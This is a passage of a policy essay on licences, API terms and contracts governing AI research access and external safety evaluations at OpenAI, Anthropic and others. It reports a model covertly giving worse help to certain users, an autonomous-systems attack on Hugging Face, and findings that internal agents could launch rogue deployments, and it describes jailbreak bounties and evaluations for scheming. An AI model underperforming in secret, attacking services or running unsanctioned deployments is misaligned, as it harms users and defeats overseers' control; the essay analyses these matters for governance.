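Open-source advocates object first on principle. Free software can be run for any purpose, and the Open Source Definition rules out discrimination against fields of endeavour. A licence that bans medical advice fails that test, however well-meant the ban is. The OSAI Index (2025), which rates how open AI models are, accordingly records that the Open Source Initiative does not recognise Llama 4's licence. Licensors mostly accept that such licences are not open source. RAIL explains that "open" in OpenRAIL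 means free access and flexible redistribution, a narrower claim than meeting the Open Source Definition.

The practical objections are harder to answer. BLOOM's licence forbids using the model to "disparage" others, which could cover a negative restaurant review. It also allows only "lawful purposes", so a journalist in a country that outlaws criticism of the government might breach the licence by using BLOOM to write such criticism. BigScience is unlikely to sue over either, but the terms still constrain cautious companies more than harassers, who can ignore them.

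Restrictions also make it harder to combine software. The GPL, a widely used open-source licence, forbids anyone who redistributes the code from adding further restrictions, so a developer cannot put GPL code under a RAIL. Developers can avoid this conflict by licensing code and weights separately, as BigScience did when it used Apache 2.0 for the resources used to develop BLOOM and the RAIL for the model. That doesn't help someone who merges two models, since the result has to satisfy both licences. If another company copied Meta's naming rule, nobody could lawfully distribute a merger of its model with Llama, because the merged model's name could not begin with both required names.

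BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, a set of questions and answers, addresses why BigCode should decide which uses are appropriate. The licensors' best answer is that developers who cannot afford custom contracts would otherwise have to choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and not releasing it. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had used behavioural-use licences, and a common theme was the tension between wanting to be open and worrying about misuse. The sample is small and includes only people who had already chosen these licences, but the dilemma is real. The licensors also argue that legislation is slow and cannot anticipate each model's flaws.

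McDuff and colleagues propose standard clauses to make licences less vague and more compatible. They sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types and found a lot of overlap, so a shared vocabulary looks achievable. It would save lawyers' time, though a standard ban on disparagement would still be vague.

Licensors also argue that the clauses can work without lawsuits. Contractor and colleagues expect large organisations to police themselves, because their lawyers review software licences before anyone uses the software. This is plausible for a hospital or a bank, but not for an anonymous person making malware, who can also download a comparable model under an MIT licence. Behavioural-use clauses are therefore most useful against careless uses by respectable organisations, and drafters should write short, specific clauses for those organisations, based on what the model does badly.

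## API terms and researcher access programmes

A researcher who uses a closed model through an API has no copy of the weights to lose or pass on. The contract is usually the provider's standard business terms and the policies they incorporate. Providers write these mainly for companies that build products, so several questions that matter to researchers have no clear answer in the text.

### What the standard terms forbid

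OpenAI's current Services Agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online terms. The list of restrictions has identical wording in OpenAI's May 2025 version and in the version for US government customers that OpenAI had cleared in April 2026. ConductAtlas dates Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* to June 2025. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) took effect on March 23, 2026.

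All three companies forbid customers to use their services to develop competing models, and none of them defines "compete". The bans cover more than distillation, so a developer who asks the model to debug the training code for a rival model is probably in breach, even if none of the answers end up in the training data. But distillation is the main worry. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating over 16 million exchanges through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026).

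OpenAI's and Google's terms also prohibit reverse engineering. OpenAI's definition includes "model extraction or stealing attacks", and Google's ban mentions parameter weights. A study that tries to infer a model's architecture from its log-probabilities would therefore need permission, even if its purpose is academic.

API terms also restrict bypassing safeguards. OpenAI forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and Google forbids even attempting to do so. Anthropic's commercial terms have no such clause, but they incorporate a Usage Policy that bans jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse) to get harmful output without prior authorisation, so researchers know to request that authorisation.

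Automated collection through an API is less of a problem, because APIs exist for software to use, but customers must stay within the rate limits. Anthropic's consumer terms, however, forbid scraping the chat website. Under Google's terms, customers may not "analyze, train on, or otherwise learn from" answers that Gemini bases on Google Search results. Read literally, this rules out a study of how accurate those answers are.

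None of the three sets of terms forbids benchmarking or requires the provider's approval before a paper comes out. This is generous for the software industry, where some database companies have long banned customers from publishing benchmark results. OpenAI's agreement forbids either party to make "any public statement about its relationship with the other" without written permission. A press release about "our partnership with OpenAI" would therefore need permission. A paper that reports test results should be safe, since OpenAI's separate publication policy welcomes research on its API, but the agreement prevails if the two conflict.

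Users also accept some monitoring. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. Google logs paying customers' prompts and responses for a limited time to detect violations. On the free tier, Google may also use prompts and responses to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them, so the paid tier is a better choice for groups that test safeguards with sensitive prompts. Free-tier users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK get the paid tier's protections.

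### A worked example

Suppose a university group has no special agreement with the provider of a closed model. The group wants to measure how often the model's safeguards fail, and then train a small model on the outputs.

| What the group does | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores answers to harmless questions and publishes the results | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, except for answers based on Google Search |
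| Sends plainly worded harmful requests and counts the refusals | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Tries jailbreaks | Forbidden | Forbidden without authorisation | Forbidden |
| Trains a classifier to sort answers into safe and unsafe | Allowed if the group keeps it to itself | Allowed unless it competes | Allowed unless it competes |
| Trains a small chatbot for its own experiments | Unclear | Unclear, but Anthropic can approve it | Unclear |
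| Publishes the chatbot's weights | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden without approval | Probably forbidden |

It is unclear whether a research group may count how often a model refuses harmful requests, because the companies' policies forbid seeking harmful content and the group has to ask for it, even though it hopes the model will refuse. No sensible company would sue over this. The realistic risk is that an automated system flags the experiment as an attack and suspends the account partway through. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that a customer is breaking the rules, and accepts no liability for data lost as a result. The group can limit the disruption by saving its results as it goes and keeping the experiment off the account that the rest of the university depends on.

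The classifier falls under an exception in OpenAI's terms. Customers may use outputs to develop models that mainly "categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they do not distribute the models or sell access to them. A group that relies on this exception may therefore have to publish its paper without the classifier, although many journals and conferences encourage authors to release their models. If the group releases the classifier, it has to argue that the classifier does not compete with OpenAI, which offers its own tool for flagging harmful text.

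It is debatable whether the small chatbot competes with the provider's assistant. The group can argue that nobody would pay for a weak research model. The provider can reply that the chatbot is a general-purpose assistant trained to imitate the provider's own, and that it takes customers at the cheap end of the market. The provider's argument becomes much stronger once the weights are public, because anyone can then build a product on them. It is also unclear whether a court would enforce the ban.

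Publishing only a large dataset of Claude's answers arguably still breaches Anthropic's terms, under which customers may not "support any third party's attempt" to train a competing model. Customers own their outputs but remain bound by their agreement on how to use them, and Anthropic transfers its rights in the outputs only "subject to Customer's compliance" with the terms.

The simplest solution is for the group to test the closed model's safeguards but generate the training data with an open-weight model under an Apache or MIT licence, neither of which restricts training. If the research question requires the closed model's outputs, the group should get written approval that names the model to be trained and states whether its weights can be published.

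### Do Anthropic's terms bar open-weight research?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and safety tests. In one paragraph, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give worse help to people working on frontier language models without telling them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the methods, which included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activations with "steering vectors".

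Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the limits "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called them "secret sabotage". Some critics concluded that Anthropic's terms forbid research meant to advance open-weight models.

Anthropic's commercial terms ban using Claude to train "competing AI models". They do not mention open-weight models, so the ban applies whether the weights are open or closed. The March 2024 terms used the same words (Anthropic, 2024). A university can therefore use Claude to study how open-weight models store facts, or to build a safety filter for them. It probably can't use Claude to build a free general-purpose model that people would choose instead of Claude, because a free product can still compete.

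The consumer terms, which cover personal subscriptions, are worse for researchers. They forbid developing competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". The clause most naturally covers only competing models, but a cautious university lawyer could read it as a ban on training any model. The system card links to these consumer terms to support its claim that developing competing models already violates the terms. Researchers are therefore better off using an API account under the commercial terms.

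The critics had a better case against the safeguard itself. Anthropic's classifiers detect topics such as pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and chip design. They can't determine whether a project breaches the contract or whether the finished model will compete, so they can block work that the terms allow. Anthropic estimated that the original safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the share is presumably much larger among people who train language models.

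Hiding the safeguard was especially bad for research, because a group comparing models on machine-learning tasks could have unknowingly published scores for a deliberately weakened Fable. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be sturdier and takes longer to build, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. The company apologised within about a day and made the safeguard visible, according to a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. In the apps, flagged requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. The API rejects flagged requests and gives a reason, unless the developer has switched on automatic fallback. Anyone running a benchmark should leave fallback off or check each response for it, because otherwise the score may be an average of two models.

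OpenAI's agreement requires it to notify customers if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", and customers may then terminate the agreement. Researchers would need a stronger clause that also covers limits on individual requests.

### Programmes that relax the terms

Some researchers can get more than the standard terms allow, but the programmes differ a great deal in what they relax.

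Research credits lower the price of API use but leave the other terms, including those on publication, unchanged. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 of free API use to approved projects, and Anthropic has a similar programme for work on AI safety and alignment. Applicants describe their project, and the company decides whether to approve it. Credits don't authorise jailbreaking or training a competing model, so a group that needs to do either should ask for permission separately and get the answer in writing.

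Anthropic offers some vetted users Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but with safeguards lifted in some areas. At launch, Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, which it runs in collaboration with the US government. It also planned a wider trusted access programme. For biology, the system card describes access for "vetted users with targeted beneficial use cases". An academic who wants to study Mythos 5 out of curiosity about its behaviour doesn't obviously fit either description.

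OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, announced in February 2026, is easier for individuals to join. Users verify their identity to get fewer refusals on security work, and researchers who need a more permissive model can apply to an invitation-only tier. The usage policies still apply to everyone. Providers keep monitoring vetted users because an identity check doesn't show what they will do with the answers. Applicants should also settle in advance when they can publish, because a paper about a flaw in someone else's software usually has to wait until the flaw is fixed.

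Bug bounties pay people to attack the safeguards, which the standard terms forbid, but they can require participants to keep their findings secret. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would get GPT-5 to answer ten biosafety questions. It chose the participants from applicants and people it already trusted, and they had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers and findings. Secrecy is reasonable for a working method of extracting dangerous biological information, but it suits doctoral students poorly because they need to publish, and it lets OpenAI decide whether the public hears that a safeguard failed.

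Fine-tuning access helps with the second half of the university's project. OpenAI lets customers use outputs to fine-tune the models it offers for that purpose. The group could therefore train a small OpenAI model on a larger one's answers and publish its findings, but the tuned weights would stay on OpenAI's servers, where other researchers could not inspect them. Google keeps tuning data only in connection with the tuned model and deletes it when the customer deletes the model.

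### The case for a safe harbour

All of these programmes let the company choose who studies its products. Shayne Longpre and colleagues objected to this in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), the origin of most later proposals. They argued that researchers avoid useful safety work, or keep quiet about the results, because they fear lawsuits and account bans. They considered access programmes a poor substitute for independent access because companies can favour friendly applicants and fund too few of them.

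"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two promises to researchers. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. To make the technical safe harbour workable, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, or at least give suspended researchers a proper appeal.

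Companies worry that people would use a safe harbour as cover for misuse. Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be testing the safeguards, and their prompts might look identical to a researcher's. This worry is weak for the legal promise, because a court or the company can examine the evidence afterwards, and a person who sold the instructions or never reported the flaw would lose the protection. Account suspensions are harder because the company has to decide within minutes, before anyone knows what the user will do. Vetting researchers in advance solves much of this problem but excludes people without an institution behind them.

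Developers have adopted only narrow legal protections for researchers. Several promised in 2024 not to sue security researchers who follow their disclosure policies, but they wrote those promises for conventional software flaws, and some kept sole discretion to decide who was acting in good faith. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that developers can adopt. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, still contain no exception for safety testing, and neither do Anthropic's commercial terms or Google's additional terms for Gemini.

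Large customers can get better terms. OpenAI's standard agreement lets it suspend anyone who violates the agreement. The US government's version permits suspension only to comply with the law or deal with a security emergency, and for no longer than reasonably necessary. A university has less bargaining power, but it could ask for the smaller concession that the provider call a named person before suspending the project's account, except in an emergency.

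## Agreements with outside safety evaluators

Specialist evaluators can often negotiate terms that a university group would never get, because developers want independent findings they can cite. Two such evaluators are METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers. The developer shows the evaluator unreleased models and internal records, and the evaluator reports what it found. Like any access agreement, the contract has to protect the model, but most of the hard bargaining is over how much the developer can control what the evaluator tells others.

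### OpenAI's earlier terms

Evaluation contracts are usually secret, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from some. Evaluators had to submit anything they wanted to publish "for review and approval in writing". OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the approval clause doesn't limit its review to those grounds. The evaluator's results and the terms of the agreement both counted as OpenAI's confidential information, so evaluators needed permission to disclose either.

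Results from non-public models were also confidential. The contract defined these as models, "including versions and snapshots", that OpenAI had not released by the proposed publication date. OpenAI gives some evaluators a "helpful-only" version of a model, which answers harmful requests instead of refusing them, and releases a different version to the public. Read literally, the clause keeps results from the helpful-only version confidential even after the public version is released.

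Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, which could be most of what an evaluator sees at an AI company. It also permits disclosures "required by law or court order". This may not cover a voluntary warning to a regulator, so an evaluator should ask for an explicit right to give one.

METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular all published reports after OpenAI reviewed them, but the approval clause would have allowed OpenAI to block any of the reports.

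### METR's pilot with four developers

METR's agreements with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its assessment of February and March 2026 gave none of the companies the right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. A week before the planned publication date, it sent all four companies a draft to notify them, not to ask for approval. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

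Companies could also leave silently at any point before they approved the use of non-public information. All four participants named in the report stayed, but if a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and withdrawn, readers would never have known. The companies with the worst results have the most reason to leave, so a report on those that remain can make the industry look safer than it is.

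METR's report marks only some of the companies' redactions. METR promised to flag a redaction if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. It does not note the redaction of other interesting details that supported METR's main claims.

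METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and says this influenced both the silent exit option and its relatively high bar for challenging redactions. In its writing, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out a claim that the evaluator can't defend is good editing. Leaving out comparisons between companies is a bigger loss, because an evaluator that has seen inside four rival companies is one of the few bodies that could make them, and a government or customer would want to know which company monitors its AI agents best. The pilot still reached a conclusion that no company would have chosen for its own publicity. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue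 deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), although they could not have made them highly robust.

The ban on company approval and the one-week notice are worth copying. It is worth conceding something to remove the company's right to leave silently. A reasonable compromise would let a company leave at any time without giving reasons, but let the evaluator announce the company's departure.

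### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators much more access. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and on September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access." Altman made the promise after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

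Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why the Hugging Face attack strengthened the case for evaluators working inside a company. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The problem behind the attack arose much earlier in development, so even a perfect test of the final version could not have caught it.

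In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the non-profit research laboratory's six-week project to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

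The terms that Apollo and Transluce have described differ from those of METR's pilot, mostly by letting the evaluator say more about its restrictions.

| Term | METR's pilot | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | One month | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from AI agents that four companies use internally | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI could tell | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
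| What the company may have removed | Its own non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator discloses about limits | Redactions that it considers highly relevant to its conclusions | Working conditions, the effect of redactions, and refusals to confirm what staff said | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

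Critics quickly pointed out that this was not what Altman had promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI for its choice of evaluators and for acting without being forced to, but said the programme failed to meet the September pledge. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

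"Employee-like access" would be a poor contract term because a payroll clerk and the head of research are both employees but can see very different things. Employees also can't normally publish what they learn, and publishing is the reason for having outside evaluators. It is safer for the contract to list what the evaluator can access and which people it can contact.

### Scope and the dispute with Apollo

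OpenAI asked Apollo to assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first of two stages, OpenAI promised access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with training data, monitoring systems and researchers. (A checkpoint is a version of the model saved partway through training.)

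Less than three weeks later, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and accused Apollo of trying to influence the decision while talks continued. Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, sided with Apollo and wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the four claims.

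Nightingale is probably right on the substance, because someone who sees part of one model's training can't determine whether models have misbehaved during internal use, which happens elsewhere and can involve several models. It is harder to tell from the public descriptions whether OpenAI broke its agreement. "Selected" does not specify how many models or who selects them, and Chen's reference to "initial access" might mean that more was coming. Both sides could honestly have expected different things from the same wording.

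In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored the findings. Apollo also said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). But it went ahead with the pilot, presumably because some access now might lead to more later.

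A schedule attached to the contract would have made this dispute easier to avoid. For each claim, it would list the training runs, datasets and logs the evaluator needs and the date by which the company must provide them. If the company doesn't, the evaluator drops the claim from the assessment and must explain why in the report. The explanation protects the company's readers as well as the evaluator, since people may otherwise assume that Apollo examined all four claims and found nothing wrong.

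METR's agreement with OpenAI defines scope differently. OpenAI limited the first phase to one training run, but said METR would set its own priorities and decide what to search for within that run. METR can sample checkpoints, read records of the model's attempts at tasks and examine what the monitors flagged. A scope this narrow is acceptable if the conclusions are equally narrow. For example, METR could report that it found no serious misbehaviour in that run without suggesting anything about OpenAI's other models.

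Transluce can request additional access at any time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish each request and OpenAI's answer, which gives OpenAI an incentive to agree, or at least to have a good reason for refusing.

### Working on site and talking to staff

Transluce's staff work at OpenAI's offices on devices that OpenAI provides, which keeps sensitive files off Transluce's systems. This may also let OpenAI see which records the staff open and what they write in their notes, so OpenAI could prepare its defence before they have finished asking questions. A clause that keeps the evaluator's working notes private, except during a security investigation, would help.

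Talking to a developer's employees is at least as valuable to an evaluator as reading its files. An engineer can mention that a monitoring system was down for a week, which an evaluator might never think to look up. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

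Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. That works for an evaluator who needs a technical explanation, but an employee who wants to report a problem is unlikely to want OpenAI involved first.

Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer correctly tells Apollo that a monitor was down. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring logs and publish what it found. If it can't get the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest that the monitor was down. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

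There is a decent argument for this rule. Employees misremember, exaggerate and know only their own part of the company, and they may speak more freely if they know that nobody will quote them. A formal attestation is also better evidence than an informal remark, because the company can't easily disown it later. The drawback is that OpenAI can keep a true and important fact out of the report by staying silent. The right to report refusals reduces that problem, but much less so if the evaluator can't reveal what the question was about. The contract should permit a short description of the subject and treat a failure to answer within, say, ten working days as a refusal.

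### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

The restrictions on talking to staff came about five weeks after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI announced the dismissals on October 9, 2026, and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

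The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged colleagues from openly disagreeing about safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

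A company can authorise an employee to talk to an evaluator without authorising them to share everything, so both positions can sound reasonable. If any employee could hand over any file, the limits in the evaluator's contract would mean very little. But METR has its own duties of confidentiality, so telling METR something is far less dangerous than telling the press. If an employer treats the two alike, its employees will soon stop telling evaluators anything useful. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised.

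An agreement between a developer and an evaluator does not automatically protect the developer's employees when they talk to the evaluator, because their duties come from their employment contracts and company policies. A developer that wants its employees to speak candidly therefore has to change those documents too, by promising not to punish anyone who in good faith gives an approved evaluator information relevant to the assessment. If the information turns out to fall outside the agreed scope, the evaluator can return or delete it.

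Whistleblower law only partly fills this gap. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people within the company, but it doesn't protect outside evaluators.

### Payment and conflicts of interest

OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered payment to all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. Making payment independent of results is essential and easy to write into a contract, but an evaluator on a fixed fee still has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to be hired again.

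Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks, which seems unobjectionable because the evaluator can't bring its own copy of the model. But an evaluator that refuses money still depends on the company for access, as METR's account of its pilot shows. A contract covering several assessments in advance would reduce this dependence, because the company could not quietly drop the evaluator after one unfavorable report.

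OpenAI must also approve each staff member Transluce sends. It can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, but "conflict of interest" could be read to include having publicly criticised the company. The contract should define the term and require OpenAI to give reasons for rejecting anyone.

Goodfire's role probably shouldn't count as independent evaluation. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may be very useful to OpenAI, but a reader who wants to know whether OpenAI's models are safe should give more weight to an evaluator that hasn't recently been an acquisition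 target.

OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off rules generally stop people from moving straight between an evaluator and the company it evaluates. They matter particularly in this field because the people best qualified to evaluate an AI company are often the ones it most wants to hire.

### Redaction and delay

Apollo's redaction clause lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This is better than a general right of approval because it excludes the worst reason for removing something. The word "simply" still leaves some room for argument, since most embarrassing facts about a company's internal systems are also confidential and OpenAI could nearly always cite that as a second reason.

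The right to describe the restrictions is therefore more important than the limit on redactions. Apollo Research calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the deal in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, the agreement was confidential. Now Apollo can explain the conditions of its work and how redactions affect both its conclusions and readers' ability to check them. It was also able to complain publicly in December, which OpenAI clearly disliked.

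Transluce accepted a stricter limit. It will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its users, the public won't learn about it. This is a serious gap because some of the worst risks may arise inside the company long before a release, which is part of Apollo's case for embedded evaluators.

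Anthropic's arrangement with METR in October 2026 shows that a company can redact important evidence without suppressing the evaluator's conclusion. METR used internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

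The conclusion was unflattering, and NPR reports that it led to calls for new regulation, so the redactions did not protect Anthropic from bad news. Anthropic's reason for them is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace might well help rivals copy it. But the information is also commercially valuable, and readers can't tell which consideration mattered more. They have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see, whereas in the earlier pilot METR could state that most redactions had not affected its conclusions in any important way.

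The company could reduce the need for trust by showing the full report to another evaluator or a government institute, bound by the same confidentiality terms, which would then state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Transluce's arrangement with the committee partly serves this purpose, but the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and Transluce doesn't describe any requirement that it make its views public.

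Companies also want time to fix problems before evaluators' findings are published. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include such a delay, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a jailbreak that anyone could copy, as it does for flaws in ordinary software. It makes much less sense for a finding that the company failed to read its own monitoring alerts, because attackers would learn little from it and the public has already been exposed to the risk.

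Separate periods are therefore better, perhaps 90 days for a flaw that outsiders could exploit and two weeks for everything else. Both should start when the evaluator delivers the draft, and the evaluator should be free to publish if the company has not replied by the end of the period. The report should describe the problem as the evaluator found it, even if the company has since fixed it.

### Disputes and early exit

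Transluce takes disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI first. It can then escalate them to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee if necessary. This is quicker and cheaper than going to court, which matters in a six-week project, but everyone who hears the complaint is part of OpenAI. An outside expert whom both parties choose before the work begins could decide whether a redaction protects confidential information, usually within a few days.

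The evaluator's strongest remedy is to leave and explain why, so the contract should expressly state that the evaluator's right to describe the conditions it worked under survives termination. Otherwise a company could end the agreement and argue that this right had ended too. If the company ends the project early, the evaluator should also be able to publish its existing findings, subject to the usual redactions.

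A company can have legitimate reasons to stop an assessment, such as a suspected leak, but it shouldn't be able to use a vague suspicion to end one that is going badly for the company. The contract could let the company suspend access immediately, but require it to give its reasons in writing within a week and extend the assessment by the time lost.

### How evaluators protect what they receive

An evaluator that works for several developers holds secrets about each that the others would want to know. METR described its precautions in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only named staff can see. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and staff refer to its maker as the "playful-panda lab". Only researchers assigned to a model's evaluation can use the model or see its answers, and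 they work in a separate private copy of METR's code.

Many of METR's rules deal with ordinary carelessness. A calendar entry with a revealing title can appear on the screen outside a meeting room. An employee who confirms that METR does not have access to one company's model may, by elimination, reveal whose model it does have. Staff must also think carefully before betting on prediction markets if they might have inside knowledge. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

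The technical measures include security checks on every login, a list of programs that may run on METR's computers, and automatic monitoring for suspicious activity. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, a common form of security audit that covers whether the controls are suitably designed at a given date. A Type II audit also tests whether they worked over several months, so a developer about to share its most sensitive records might reasonably ask for one.

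Confidentiality duties limit what evaluators can say in public. METR tells its staff not to make sweeping comments about AI companies based on private information, and to avoid claiming, for example, that no company is close to a particular capability, except in official communications. A competitor could learn a great deal from such a remark, even an innocent one. But the rule also keeps some of the field's best-informed people quiet in public debates about it, and each new confidentiality agreement adds subjects they have to avoid.

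The contract should require the important precautions: a list of named users, separation from work for competitors, prompt reporting of security incidents and a deadline for deleting files. But the developer should not demand so much that only one or two evaluators can comply. A small non-profit may struggle to pay for annual audits and round-the-clock monitoring, and it could not compensate a frontier developer for a stolen model. For the most sensitive material, working on the developer's premises is usually cheaper, provided that the evaluator's notes remain its own.

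## Agreements with cloud hosts, early-access partners and governments

Evaluators mostly have to take the access a developer offers. A cloud company that supplies the developer's computers has far more bargaining power, and so does a government that can shut the developer out of a market. Agreements with cloud companies and governments are also harder to study, because the companies usually publish only summaries.

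### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's models

Microsoft probably has the widest disclosed rights to another developer's frontier models. An October 2025 agreement extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, according to Microsoft's summary (Microsoft, 2025). Its rights cover the models' weights and architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning them.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were due to end in 2030 at the latest. The summary counts models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as research, so OpenAI could shorten Microsoft's rights in a model by never releasing it. In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again. The licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention research methods, so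 outsiders can't tell whether the 2030 limit still applies.

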